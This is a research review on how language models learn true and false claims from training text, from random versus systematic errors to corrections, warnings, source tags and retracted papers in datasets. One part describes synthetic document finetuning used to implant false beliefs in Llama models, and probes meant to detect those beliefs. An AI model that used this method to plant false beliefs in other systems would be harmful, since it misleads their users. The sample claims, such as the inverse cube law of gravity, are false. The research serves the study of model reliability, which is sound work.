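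Joshi and colleagues found related behaviour in Alpaca, a model finetuned to follow instructions. Training it on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised its rate of truthful answers to other questions from 32% to 58%, as judged by people. They define truthful text as text that agrees with what most experts in a field accept. They also suggest that annotations from fact-checking websites might help a model distinguish true statements from false ones, but they didn't test this. The four-token experiment shows that a model can distinguish true text from false without relying on shared style, since the two kinds of text in that experiment differ only in whether the attributes fit.

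### When the falsehoods follow a rule

False attributes in the four-token texts are chosen at random, so no single wrong answer is as common as the right one. Krestnikov tested what happens when false text is as systematic as true text, using worked solutions to problems in arithmetic, factorising, equations and differentiation as training text. A computer algebra program confirmed which solutions were correct.

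The problem "expand and simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x" has the answer 2x + 15. In the random condition, a wrong solution contains a plausible slip, such as one that gives 2x + 11, and the slip differs from problem to problem. In the coherent condition, every wrong solution to this type of problem applies the same false rule, a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5 here. Some corpora include both a correct and a wrong solution to every problem, while others include only one solution to each problem, which is correct half the time.

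Pairwise accuracy is a misleading measure of a model's preference for correct solutions when the errors are random. It is the share of problems on which the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and divides the rest equally among ten possible errors. Each error gets 5%, so the model scores 100% although it has only copied the frequencies in its training text. A model that gave the correct solution only 30% would also score 100%, because each error would get 7%. Under a single false rule, the comparison is fair because there is only one wrong solution and it gets all the remaining probability.

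The revised paper therefore relies on the correct solution's share of the total probability, for which copying frequencies gives 50%.

| Parameters | Random errors, both solutions in training | Random errors, one solution in training | One false rule, one solution in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
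| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models preferred the truth, but much less strongly than pairwise accuracy implied. The model with a share of 59.0% had a pairwise accuracy of 87.4%. When the errors followed a single false rule, the models had no preference for the truth. Scores slightly below 50% are partly due to the false solutions being a little shorter, and therefore more probable.

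The small models' low scores in the first column may reflect weak mathematics rather than a preference for errors. Krestnikov also trained models on a corpus without any false solutions, where the score should be 100%. The largest model scored 99.7%, but the smallest scored only 64% because it hadn't learned the mathematics well enough to avoid errors of its own. A score clearly above 50% is therefore good evidence of a preference for the truth, but a score below 50% could mean either a preference for falsehood or just incompetence.

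The preference also depends on how a model is trained. In a later experiment, models were trained on less than half of a set of 500,000 texts and then tested on problems outside the set. When the errors were random, the model with 86 million parameters now scored 45.5%. Two models with a newer architecture and 418 and 474 million parameters scored 56.8% and 54.9%, while a model of similar size with an older design scored about 51%, too close to 50% to show a clear preference. When the errors followed a single false rule, all the models scored within about two and a half points of 50%.

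The type of error also affected what the models wrote. When the models with 86 million parameters wrote their own solutions, those trained with random errors factorised correctly 70% of the time, compared with 38% for those trained with one false rule.

These results suggest a limit to the work on truth directions. If the false four-token texts had all used a second fixed list of attributes that always paired France with Rome, the network could presumably have memorised both lists. It might then have formed a direction that separates the two lists, but the only evidence of which was true would have been that one was more common.

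### Errors that a model can predict

Random errors allow more possible wrong answers than a single false rule does, and the model can't predict which one will appear. Krestnikov separated these two differences with a control called the *learnable selector*. Each wrong answer to a multiplication problem is the correct product plus one of ten amounts in a table, and a digit in the problem determines which amount is added. There are ten possible errors, but a model that learns the table can predict which one will appear.

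In the models with 418 and 474 million parameters, the correct solution's share was above 50% when the errors were unpredictable and below 50% when one digit determined them. When the errors depended on two or three digits, the models learned the pattern less well and the share rose back to about 50%. The models seem to have favoured the truth when they couldn't predict the errors; having many possible errors was not enough.

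The comparison is imperfect because the corpora contained different problems. The correct solution also remained more probable than the particular error the selector picked, so a share below 50% may show only that the models had come to assign the correct solution a lower probability.

Popular misconceptions are much more like predictable errors than random slips. For example, people who believe that a broken mirror brings bad luck agree that it lasts seven years. If real models respond as these small ones did, training does not penalize such beliefs for being false.

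### When falsehood is in the majority

Krestnikov trained models of 3.5 million parameters on corpora with different proportions of correct and false solutions. When the false solutions all came from a single false rule, the models followed whichever kind of solution was more common.

| Correct / false solutions in training | Problems on which the model preferred the false solution |
|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 52.8% |
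| 40 / 60 | 72.2% |
| 30 / 70 | 85.3% |
| 20 / 80 | 90.4% |

Pairwise comparison is fair here because each problem has only one false solution. The percentages are shares of problems, so they don't mean that the model exaggerated the majority. A model that gave every false solution a probability of 60% would prefer the false solution on every problem.

Random errors influenced the models less than their frequency in training would suggest. When each correct solution in training came with four different random errors, a model that matched those frequencies would have given the correct solution 20% of the probability. Models with 86 million parameters gave it 36%, though they still gave most of the probability to errors.

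Corrective text can matter here just by making the true claim more common in the training text. A page that explains ulcers by bacteria does this whether or not it says that the older explanation was wrong. Many rebuttals reject a false claim without offering a replacement, so they don't make the true claim more common, and they often repeat the false one.

### Claims that Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, made the bolder claim that models prefer whatever compresses best, and so prefer the truth more strongly as the false alternative becomes harder to describe. Its main evidence was an experiment in which each type of problem had several false rules and the program picked one at random each time. As the number of false rules rose from one to ten, pairwise accuracy rose from 46.6% to 88.3%.

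More rules also mean that the probability is divided among more wrong answers. When Krestnikov measured the correct solution's share instead, it fell from 47.9% with one rule to 38.7% with ten. Another set of corpora used false systems that took increasing amounts of information to describe. At 86 million parameters, the shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, so the preference didn't grow there either. In the revised paper, Krestnikov withdraws the claim that it grows, and treats compression only as a possible interpretation of the difference between random errors and a single false rule.

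That last set of corpora also produced the one exception to the finding about coherent falsehood. When the false system was a single rule, the simplest one tested in that set, models of every size assigned more than half of the probability to the correct solution.

The first version also reported that models preferred correct solutions in 67% of comparisons even when 90% of the training solutions were wrong. The revised figure is 59.9%, and Krestnikov no longer counts it as evidence of a preference, because the errors were random and the probability was split among them. Summaries of the paper still repeat the original claims.

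### Checks that contradict the false rule

Two of Krestnikov's side experiments come closer to corrective text. In the first, some solutions included an observation. Under a false multiplication rule, a × b = a × (b − 1), ten rows of five should make 40 items, but the text then gives a count of 50. The published example has a cross after this count and a tick after the count that agrees with correct multiplication.

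The observations had almost no effect on how the models handled problems without observations. Their loss was at most 0.0008 higher on wrong solutions than on correct ones, compared with 0.0115 after training with random errors. The false rule always falls short by exactly *a*, so a model can learn the shortfall as another rule and predict the contradiction, and presumably the cross, while still multiplying the false way. Adding a different excuse for each failed prediction didn't help either. The models preferred the correct solution in only 48% of comparisons, though they were also less fully trained. The rival account of corrective text similarly predicts that a model learns what attracts contradiction and nothing about what is true.

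The second experiment, which the revised paper keeps in an appendix, was more encouraging. It added steps to the false solutions that check them using a different area of mathematics. Models trained on these chained problems preferred the correct solution in 70.9% of comparisons at 3.5 million parameters, 64.2% at 12 million and 60.5% at 86 million, compared with 47.2%, 49.6% and 51.4% without the checks. Perhaps these checks fail in ways that are harder to predict than a constant shortfall. But Krestnikov measured only pairwise accuracy in this experiment, so some of the improvement could come from models dividing probability among several wrong answers. For the same reason, the decline with size doesn't show that larger models benefit less.

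Apart from those ticks and crosses, neither line of work includes explicit verdicts, such as a statement that an attribute is wrong or a sentence rejecting the rule behind a solution. A natural next experiment would take the mix that left the models with no preference, equal numbers of correct solutions and solutions that follow one false rule, and add statements that the rule is wrong. The models might then shift towards the correct solutions, or only learn to write a refutation whenever the false rule appears.

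## What models learn from false claims that are marked or corrected

The training text for Krestnikov's small models contained no sentence rejecting the false rule. Other researchers have trained models on false text but put a warning above each document, labelled the source, corrected each mistake as soon as it appeared, or trained the model on the truth afterwards. The results ranged from almost no effect to a large gain in accuracy.

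### False documents with a warning at the top

*Synthetic document finetuning* makes a model accept a chosen claim by training it on thousands of machine-written documents that all assume the claim is true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to implant 24 false claims, most often in the chat model Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. A language model then listed kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, and wrote and revised examples of them. The training set for each claim combined 40,000 of these documents, about 20 million tokens, with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

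They sorted the claims by how plausible the model would find them beforehand.

| Category | Example of an implanted claim |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
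| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The method usually worked well for the first three categories. A model taught that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F also used the false temperature when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Models mostly kept their implanted claims when another model argued against those claims for four turns. Egregious claims were less robust. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

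Slocum and colleagues then added warnings to the top of every document. The simplest was one sentence describing the document as synthetic text meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue. A third, designed to be hard to miss, called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". All three weakened models' belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. Yet when asked whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified the warning and said that the documents were false.

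The same thing happened when the training text consisted of conversations between a user and an assistant, with a warning at the start of either one's message. The only arrangement that prevented belief in every category began each training conversation with a system prompt (the text that sets up a chat model's task) that labelled the story false and told the model to pretend it was true. When Slocum and colleagues later removed this prompt and asked ordinary questions, the model no longer gave the false answers. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents prevented belief in egregious claims but left some belief in the others.

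### Why the warnings did so little

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the warnings may have failed because the model did not use its ability to recognise untrustworthy text during training, or because it recognised the text as false but learned the claim anyway. They think the instruction to pretend worked because the training changed a part of the model used for role-play and left its usual way of answering unchanged.

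The failure of the warnings may have a simpler explanation in the log loss. If a document starts with a warning and then asserts that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model still has to predict the word "cube". It can lower its loss by making "cube" more likely only after a warning, or by making it more likely everywhere. Both changes reduce the loss on that document equally. Only other text about gravity would penalise the second change, and a random sample of 40,000 web pages contains little of it. Training therefore still rewards the model for learning a claim that a human reader would discard because of the warning.

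This could also explain why egregious claims were different. Much more of what the model has already learned depends on the inverse square law than on whether Dustin Johnson joined LIV Golf, so with the law it may be easier to change the prediction only after a warning than to change it everywhere.

The instruction to pretend may also have worked because the system prompt contained the false story. The model could predict much of the conversation by copying from the prompt, so training may have stored less of the story in its parameters. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because the longer warnings also summarised the story and did not prevent belief in plausible claims. Chat models are trained extensively to follow system prompts, though, so they may have copied more readily from those than from a preamble to a document.

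A later experiment shows that a model can learn to keep false claims separate without any instruction to pretend. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about many different false claims. Each document began with a tag that stated its claim as a fact. They wanted the model to believe whatever the tag stated, but only while the tag was present. They tested three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters. Only the lowest rate kept belief at its original level when the tag was absent. At two and four times that rate, the model believed the false claims even without the tag. The training data also included ordinary questions without a tag, answered as the original model would answer them, which encouraged the model to treat the two situations differently. Slocum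 and colleagues' documents with warnings encouraged this much less.

### Whether an internal signal of falsity survives

A model might give the implanted answer while still representing the claim internally as false, so a warning could have an effect that does not appear in the model's answers. Slocum and colleagues used probes trained on true and false general knowledge to look for such a representation after ordinary synthetic document finetuning. For most claims that were not egregious, the probes classified the implanted version as true and the correct original as false.

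They then tried a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics, with correct labels for the implanted falsehoods, and tested it on the remaining one. These probes recognised most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. Even a successful probe may have detected traces of the synthetic documents' wording rather than disbelief, because those documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do.

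Sutradhar and Roger's test needed no labelled examples. They used a *Jacobian lens*, which estimates the words that a model's middle-layer activations make it more likely to produce. They then counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" among them. In the original model, these words appeared far more often when the prompt contained a false claim than when the prompt was empty. A model finetuned on documents about one false claim no longer showed this increase for that claim, but still showed it for other false claims. In the model trained to believe the tag, the words appeared about as often for false claims inside the tag as for true ones.

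The signal therefore disappeared only where training had taught the model to accept the claim, and the model could still react to other falsehoods. The lens detects only what resembles words for falsity, so the model could represent disbelief in a way the lens misses. None of the documents in these tests carried a warning, so we don't know whether a model trained on documents marked as false would keep an internal signal that doesn't show in its answers. If it did, we would underestimate what it had learned from the warnings by looking only at its answers.

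### Learning which sources to trust

Taking the warnings into account would not have helped the model predict the rest of the training text in those experiments. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) used training text in which distinguishing between sources did help, and tested whether the model would then learn more from a source that had been reliable.

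The researchers invented aliases for 4,000 famous people, each a random string of letters. A definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags were also random strings, and two of them each stood for a different source.

In the first stage, a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters was trained on definitions that matched aliases to people, and on separate questions and answers about the aliases. When a definition carried the reliable tag, the answers fitted the person named. For example, if xyz was defined as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". When a definition carried the unreliable tag, the answers fitted somebody else. Learning the definitions could therefore help the model predict the answers only when they were tagged as reliable.

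In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases. All of these definitions were correct this time, though some had the reliable tag and others the unreliable one. When then asked about the new aliases, the model answered correctly more often if the definition had come with the reliable tag.

Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, because it contained no questions. The model predicted both kinds of definition about equally well, so it had not simply learned the wording of one kind better. The tags couldn't have had a meaning from pretraining, since they were random and changed in each of the 20 runs. The first stage must therefore have altered how much the model learned from each kind of definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning*, meaning that ordinary training changed how the model would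 later learn, although nobody designed it to.

Alternatively, the model may have learned all the definitions equally well and checked the tag when it answered. To test this, the researchers trained a probe to predict, from the model's activations as it processed a question, which tag had appeared in the alias's definition. The probe did no better than chance when the definitions were in the usual order. It succeeded when the alias came before the tag, so the model may have checked the tag in that arrangement.

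The effect was small but consistent. It grew with model size and became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, because the model has to know some facts about Cleopatra to notice that a definition fits the answers. The effect weakened as they increased the number of examples in each training step and practically vanished when each step used the whole dataset, although the model then learned everything less well. They suspect that training on few examples per step tends to lead to parameters for which learning a reliable definition also improves the answers to questions about it. The gradients gave some support for this, but they did not find a conclusive explanation.

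The second stage also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with this new tag than on those with the reliable one, a result the researchers could not explain. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag. The two-stage experiment is therefore better evidence that the model learned to distrust a bad source than that it learned to place extra trust in a good one.

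The model could learn only which source agreed with the rest of the training text, as in Joshi and colleagues' experiment with personas. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that a widespread conspiracy theory could make its promoters look reliable in the same way. A source's reputation could also outweigh the evidence about a particular claim. When each tag correctly indicated whether a definition was right in 95% of cases, the model absorbed the reliable source's wrong definitions more than the unreliable source's right ones, even though it had trained on questions and answers that showed which definitions were right.

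In a side experiment, the researchers skipped the first stage and replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not". The model was better at naming the person behind an alias after "is" than after "is not". But "is" had no advantage on questions about the person's attributes, such as the country where they lived. Like the warnings, the word "not" had only a limited effect on what the model learned from the sentence.

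If models learn to trust sources during pretraining, they should believe synthetic documents more when those documents appear authoritative. Slocum and colleagues tested this by rewriting their documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and found no real difference in belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic. Llama 3.3 70B is unlikely to have been too small to show the effect, since it is 25 times the size of the Pythia model. One possible reason the citations made no real difference is that real sources are less consistently right or wrong than the tags in the Pythia experiment. Another is that 40,000 documents in complete agreement may be convincing regardless of who appears to have written them.

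### Mistakes followed at once by their corrections

Warnings and tags come before a claim. When a correction follows a claim instead, the model has to predict the correction. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on school-style mathematics problems with corrections of this kind.

The problems are about quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom of a school. Each step of a solution calculates one quantity, which is possible only if earlier steps have supplied the numbers it needs. A program inserted false starts into some of the training data. In a false start, the solution began to calculate a quantity before those numbers were available. A special token then signalled that the solution was going back, and the next step was either a possible one or, sometimes, another false start. All the models were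 trained on the same number of tokens, so those trained on more mistakes were trained on fewer problems.

The training problems needed at most 15 operations in one version of the data and at most 21 in another, and the tests included harder problems. The last column below shows results on problems with 23 operations for models trained on the 15-operation version, with the question placed before the description.

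| Chance of a mistake before each step | Average accuracy on all tests | Accuracy with 23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | 78.3% |
| 5% | 93.3% | 78.8% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 81.7% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 88.3% |
| 40% | 96.4% | 90.2% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 94.5% |

The models made mistakes far less often than they saw them in training. With a 20% chance of a mistake before each step in the training data, they retried a step fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. At 50%, they retried two to four times. Ye and colleagues also excluded the mistaken steps from the loss, so the models weren't trained to predict them. This reduced the number of retries at the 50% level but made little difference to accuracy, which averaged 97.7% instead of 97.5%.

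The models could avoid the mistakes because the mistakes varied from one example to the next. Suppose two correct steps and eight wrong ones are possible at a given point, and half of the training examples contain a mistake there. Each correct step then has a probability of about 25% and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that writes the most likely step will write a correct one. A mistake that always took the same form would be harder to avoid, as with Krestnikov's single false rule.

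Detecting mistakes was not enough to produce these gains. Even in models pretrained only on correct solutions, a lightly trained classifier predicted with 99% accuracy whether a given quantity could be calculated yet. It caught about 60% of the models' own mistakes just after they made them. When Ye and colleagues made the models retry each time the classifier detected an error, accuracy on problems with 23 operations rose only from about 78% to 80%, compared with about 95% after pretraining on mistakes and corrections.

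In another version of the experiment, a program took a step from later in the solution, inserted it too early, and followed it with the signal to go back. Some of these steps weren't really mistakes, because they were already possible at that point, but the training worked almost as well. Its main benefit may therefore be to discourage the model from skipping ahead. A model can check a step in these problems against what the text has already established, without knowing anything about the outside world. The experiment is therefore good evidence that corrections can teach a model to reason more carefully, but much weaker evidence about the effect of corrections to a drug trial or a news report.

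### Training on the truth afterwards

Journals publish many corrections months or years after the original claim, when the claim may already be in a model's training data. Tian and Rizoiu (*Misinformation Without Triggers*, 2026) imitated this by training models on false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and then on true ones. They tested what the models would answer and whether somebody relying on those answers would make the right decision.

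The second test was a game with eight cards, each showing a city. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picked the card that best fitted the answers. This rule finds the right card even if one answer is wrong. Random guessing would find it 12.5% of the time. None of the training text mentioned the game.

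After training on 1,000 false statements about each country, eight models from several families preferred the false capital in 96–100% of direct comparisons, but their answers in the game led to it only 3–21% of the time. The models could still use much of what they had learned before this training.

Tian and Rizoiu studied correction in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. In one version of the experiment, false statements replaced every true statement about the chosen countries in the training text. After further training on the true statements, the model preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but won the game only 10.8% of the time on average, slightly worse than guessing. A model trained on true statements throughout, for the same number of steps, won 88.4% of the time.

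Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restored the answer but not the decisions built on it. In their own results, however, the falsely trained model had won 81–94% of its games before the correction, so the correction repaired the direct answer but ruined performance in the game. The model had not gone back to the false capital, which accounted for only 25 of the 825 choices. Its yes-or-no answers had become almost random, and it answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was correct. The earlier false training must have contributed, since training a truthful model on the same true statements did no such damage. But this looks like damage to the model's ability to answer one type of question, and doesn't show that the false belief survived the correction.

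In the other version, the training text for each country contained 1,000 false statements and 465 true ones, a mix closer to that of web text. Correction brought the preference for the true capital to 98.8%, and the success rate in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. Some traces of the false training remained, however. The corrected model preferred the true capital by a much smaller margin than a model that had never trained on the falsehood. When told to use the false capital in the game, it did so on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the other model.

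We can't be sure that the true statements made the difference, because the two versions also differed in their false pairings and training data. The result for the first version comes from three runs with one model. Tian and Rizoiu tried several other combinations of model and subject, but in most of them even the truthfully trained models played the game too badly for a fair comparison.

In the second version, they stopped the false statements and continued training on geography that left out the affected countries. The number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165, so the model needed the true statements to recover.

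### Corrected posts about the bushfires

Tian and Rizoiu's other study used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts reported that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained one set of models on the false posts, a second on corrected versions, and a third on neutral text. The corrected posts replaced the false ones, so the study tested replacing an error in the training text, not correcting a model that had already learned it.

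| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers with a wrong number of people charged | Wrong decisions based on the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 | 86 of 96 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 48 of 96 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 68 of 96 |

Models trained on the corrected posts mostly avoided the false story about arrests, but they were just as likely to give a wrong number of charges as models trained on the false posts. They often gave 14 instead of 24. The decisions in the last column depended on whether the number was above 50 or 100, so an answer of 14 still led to the right decision. Models trained on neutral text rarely gave a number in their accounts of the fires, but when asked for one they often answered 133.

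In a further experiment, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. When the text gave the correct number, 24, but described the people as arrested for arson, 58% of the answers repeated the claim about arrests. When it gave the wrong number, 183, but described the charges correctly, none did. Correcting only the number therefore did little to remove the false claim. This matters because many real corrigenda change only one figure.

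Putting a correction in the prompt was much more effective. When Tian and Rizoiu's prompts explained the difference between charges and other legal action, all 12 answers from the models trained on false posts left out the claim about arrests. Slocum and colleagues had less success when they told their models that the finetuning had included something false and that the models should answer from common sense. Their prompt did not give the right answer, and their models had trained on 40,000 false documents per claim, compared with 100 false passages in Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire study.

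### Why the results differ

The four training experiments differ in several ways at once, so we can't tell from their main results alone which differences matter.

| Experiment | Position of the correction | Correct replacement given | What the model could check the claim against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings (Slocum and colleagues) | Before the claim | No | What it already knew, if anything |
| Source tags (Krasheninnikov and colleagues) | Tag before the claim, evidence elsewhere | Only by implication | Questions and answers in other documents |
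| Inserted mistakes (Ye and colleagues) | Straight after the mistake | Yes | The problem itself |
| Capitals (Tian and Rizoiu) | In later training | Yes | What it knew from pretraining |

Whether the model can check the claim seems to matter most. Ye and colleagues' models could check every step and benefited greatly. Warnings worked on egregious claims, which conflict with much of what a model knows, but failed on claims about recent events, which conflict with little or nothing it knows. Even the effect of the tags depended on answers that the model could compare with the definitions. The capitals are a partial exception, because the model knew them before the false training, yet its performance in the game still collapsed after the correction in one version.

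A replacement helps by making the true claim more common in the training text, which stopping the false statements doesn't do. But a replacement can be hard to learn if little else in the text supports it. With the bushfire posts, for example, no model reported the correct figure of 24 by the end of training.

How much a warning's position matters is harder to judge, because none of these experiments moved the same warning from before a claim to after it. Slocum and colleagues' warnings revealed the verdict at the top, as a headline can, so their results are weak evidence against the argument that predicting a verdict rewards a model for knowing the truth.

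The amount of training also matters. Slocum and colleagues implanted a false fact using *LoRA*, a form of finetuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. But when Ye and colleagues took models pretrained on correct solutions and used LoRA to train them on mistakes and corrections, accuracy barely improved. Finetuning all the parameters did improve it, given enough data. Discounting a claim because of a warning may likewise be hard for a model to learn from a short round of finetuning. It might learn to do so in pretraining, where the skill could be useful across many different documents.

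Llama 3.3 70B had already been pretrained on a large amount of web text, which must have included many hoaxes labelled as hoaxes and myths labelled as myths. It had learned to recognise a warning when asked about one, but the warning still didn't reduce what it learned from the text below, at least when the claim was plausible and the model had thousands of documents to learn from.

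## How many corrections reach the training text, and whether models know of them

In the training experiments described so far, researchers decided how often a false claim came with a correction. Nobody decides this for real training text, because developers collect papers, laws and web pages in bulk, often without their corrections.

### Uncorrected errors in public datasets

In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched four public training datasets for text that an official body had since corrected or withdrawn. The corrections were corrigenda to EU laws, verified errata to internet standards, and retractions of scientific papers.

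| Dataset | What Gracia searched for | What the dataset contained |
|---|---|---|
| peS2o (scientific papers) | 38,422 retracted papers | About 12,200 of them, 79% with no mention of the retraction anywhere in the corpus |
| EurlexResources (EU law) | 2,082 corrected passages | The uncorrected wording of 1,989 (95.5%) |
| FineWeb-2 (French and Italian web pages) | 1,764 corrected passages of EU law | Copies of at least 124 errors (7.0%) |
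| A sample of FineWeb (English web pages) | 2,321 errata to internet standards | Copies of at least 60 errors (2.6%) |

The 79% comes from a sample of 145 papers and implies that peS2o contains roughly 9,700 retracted papers with no sign that a journal withdrew them. Developers who use peS2o normally add web text, which includes some retraction notices and news reports, so a model may still be trained on text that mentions the retraction.

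The legal dataset contains EU acts as first published, and Gracia found no corrigenda in the files he checked. The French version of one directive, for example, mistakenly requires records to be kept for at least one year instead of two. Of 100 errors drawn at random, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. The number falls to 20 without scope, the most debatable of these categories.

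The web counts are minimums, because Gracia's procedure covered at most five pages for each legal correction. They also depend on which date he used for each erratum. He counted a copied error only if the page dated from more than a month after someone reported the erratum. When he used the date of the erratum's last update instead, 58 of the 60 copied errors in internet standards no longer counted, mostly because of a mass update of the records in 2019.

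Several of his checks failed. The first search rule for the legal dataset passed only 24 of 30 test cases, so he changed it, and the new rule passed all 30 cases in a fresh set. The rule for matching retracted papers passed 25 of 30. He kept that rule, found that 145 of another 150 matches were right, and adjusted his estimate to allow for the errors. He tried twice to measure how often web pages copy legal errors, failed both times, and used the minimum count instead.

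One AI model, Anthropic's Claude, did all the reading and classifying, and other sessions of Claude checked the work, so a consistent misreading could have gone unnoticed. A law student reviewed the published examples, but no person reviewed the other cases. Gracia also has a commercial interest in the subject, because he co-founded Loxyn, which develops the measuring tool he used and markets knowledge tools to businesses. These doubts apply less to the 95.5% figure than to the severity figures, because the 95.5% comes mainly from a search for exact wording.

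### Which version models give

Gracia then asked five models, with 7 billion to 235 billion parameters, 59 questions about serious legal errors without showing them any documents. In 57% of their answers, the models gave neither the erroneous version nor the corrected one, and a model said it didn't know in only one of the 295 answers. When the models gave one of the two versions, it was the erroneous one 45% of the time.

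That figure doesn't show that the models had absorbed the errors. A model that had learned only the original text would give the erroneous version nearly every time, and one that guessed between the two versions would give it about half the time. With so few questions, the true figure could be anywhere from 31% to 60%, which is consistent with guessing. But guessing can't explain all the answers, because all five models gave the erroneous version on three questions and the corrected version on six. They may have learned those passages from similar training text, or one version may have sounded more natural.

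A second test measured more directly whether the models could recognise the correction. Gracia showed them both versions of a passage and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected version 53% of the time, and naming the law made no difference. The four larger models mostly answered "B" whatever the content. Each pair appeared in both orders, so always answering "B" would score 50%. When each version carried its date and a label identifying it as the original or the corrigendum, the models chose correctly 93% of the time, and the four larger ones almost always did.

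Gracia suggests adding such labels to training data. His test shows that models can use a label in the prompt, which is much easier than using one during training. When Slocum and colleagues put warnings above training documents, the warnings did little to stop models from learning plausible falsehoods.

He also looked for a direct effect of the legal dataset by comparing a model trained on a legal collection that includes EurlexResources with the general model it was built from. He expected the legal model to assign the erroneous wording the higher likelihood more often. The legal model did this for 53.0% of the pairs and the general model for 54.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. So we have good evidence that the errors are in the data and that models can't reliably identify which version applies, but no evidence that these datasets caused the wrong answers.

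### Whether models know about retractions

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three open-weight models on 161 retracted articles that had attracted a great deal of attention on social media. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. He gave the models each article's title and abstract and asked whether it had been retracted. GPT OSS 120B wrongly answered no for 82% of the articles, Gemma 3 27B for 84% and DeepSeek R1 70B for 88%.

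For many of the wrong answers, the models explained that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction, so they may have answered from that text alone. When they correctly said that a paper had been retracted, they usually got the reasons partly or completely wrong. For example, Gemma attributed the retraction of a paper on superconductivity to problems including fabricated data, but the journal's notice gave different reasons, including an inaccurate account of where the materials came from. Gemma seems to have partly remembered the retraction without understanding what was wrong with the paper.

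Thelwall also asked models about 34,070 articles that journals had not retracted. Given the full text, the models raised 55 false alarms. Nearly half of the answers in that test were missing or unreadable, but 55 is only about 0.1% of the roughly 49,000 usable ones. Given just the title and abstract, the models raised 28 false alarms. They should have raised many more if they flagged any paper that looked doubtful.

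When Thelwall asked the same three models whether articles from these journals contained "clear errors" of method, they answered yes for 58% to nearly 100% of the articles, depending on the model and journal. In a small manual check, he found that some of the alleged errors were trivial or not errors at all. Favourable assessments of the articles therefore don't explain why the models didn't claim they had been retracted.

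This counts against a crude version of the rival account, in which a model predicts "retracted" whenever a paper looks bad. But a model that used cues more carefully would also wrongly label few papers as retracted, because retraction is rare. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, followed 10.5 million biomedical papers from February 2024 to October 2026. Journals retracted 0.041% of them. The share was 0.27% for papers that cited one already retracted paper, and 2.3% for those that cited five or more, excluding reviews. Even for that last group, a model that always answered "not retracted" would be right almost 98% of the time.

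Cues this modest can't easily explain how the models recognised 12–18% of the retracted articles. But Thelwall's retracted articles were famous and often sensational, while his comparison articles were the ordinary contents of eight journals. A model could have learned that papers announcing near-room-temperature superconductors tend to be retracted. All three models flagged the same 14 articles, far more agreement than chance would produce, but they could have memorised the same retractions or relied on the same cues. A better comparison would use equally sensational articles that have not been retracted.

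Cues can also go out of date. Mohasel Arjomandi ranked papers by how often their journal had retracted other papers. Journals later retracted 6.8% of the top 1,000 papers in a ranking made at the end of September 2023, just before a wave of mass retractions. They retracted only one of the top 1,000 in a ranking made four months later, after the wave had passed. A model that had learned to treat papers in those journals as unreliable would by then have been relying on a pattern that had largely disappeared.

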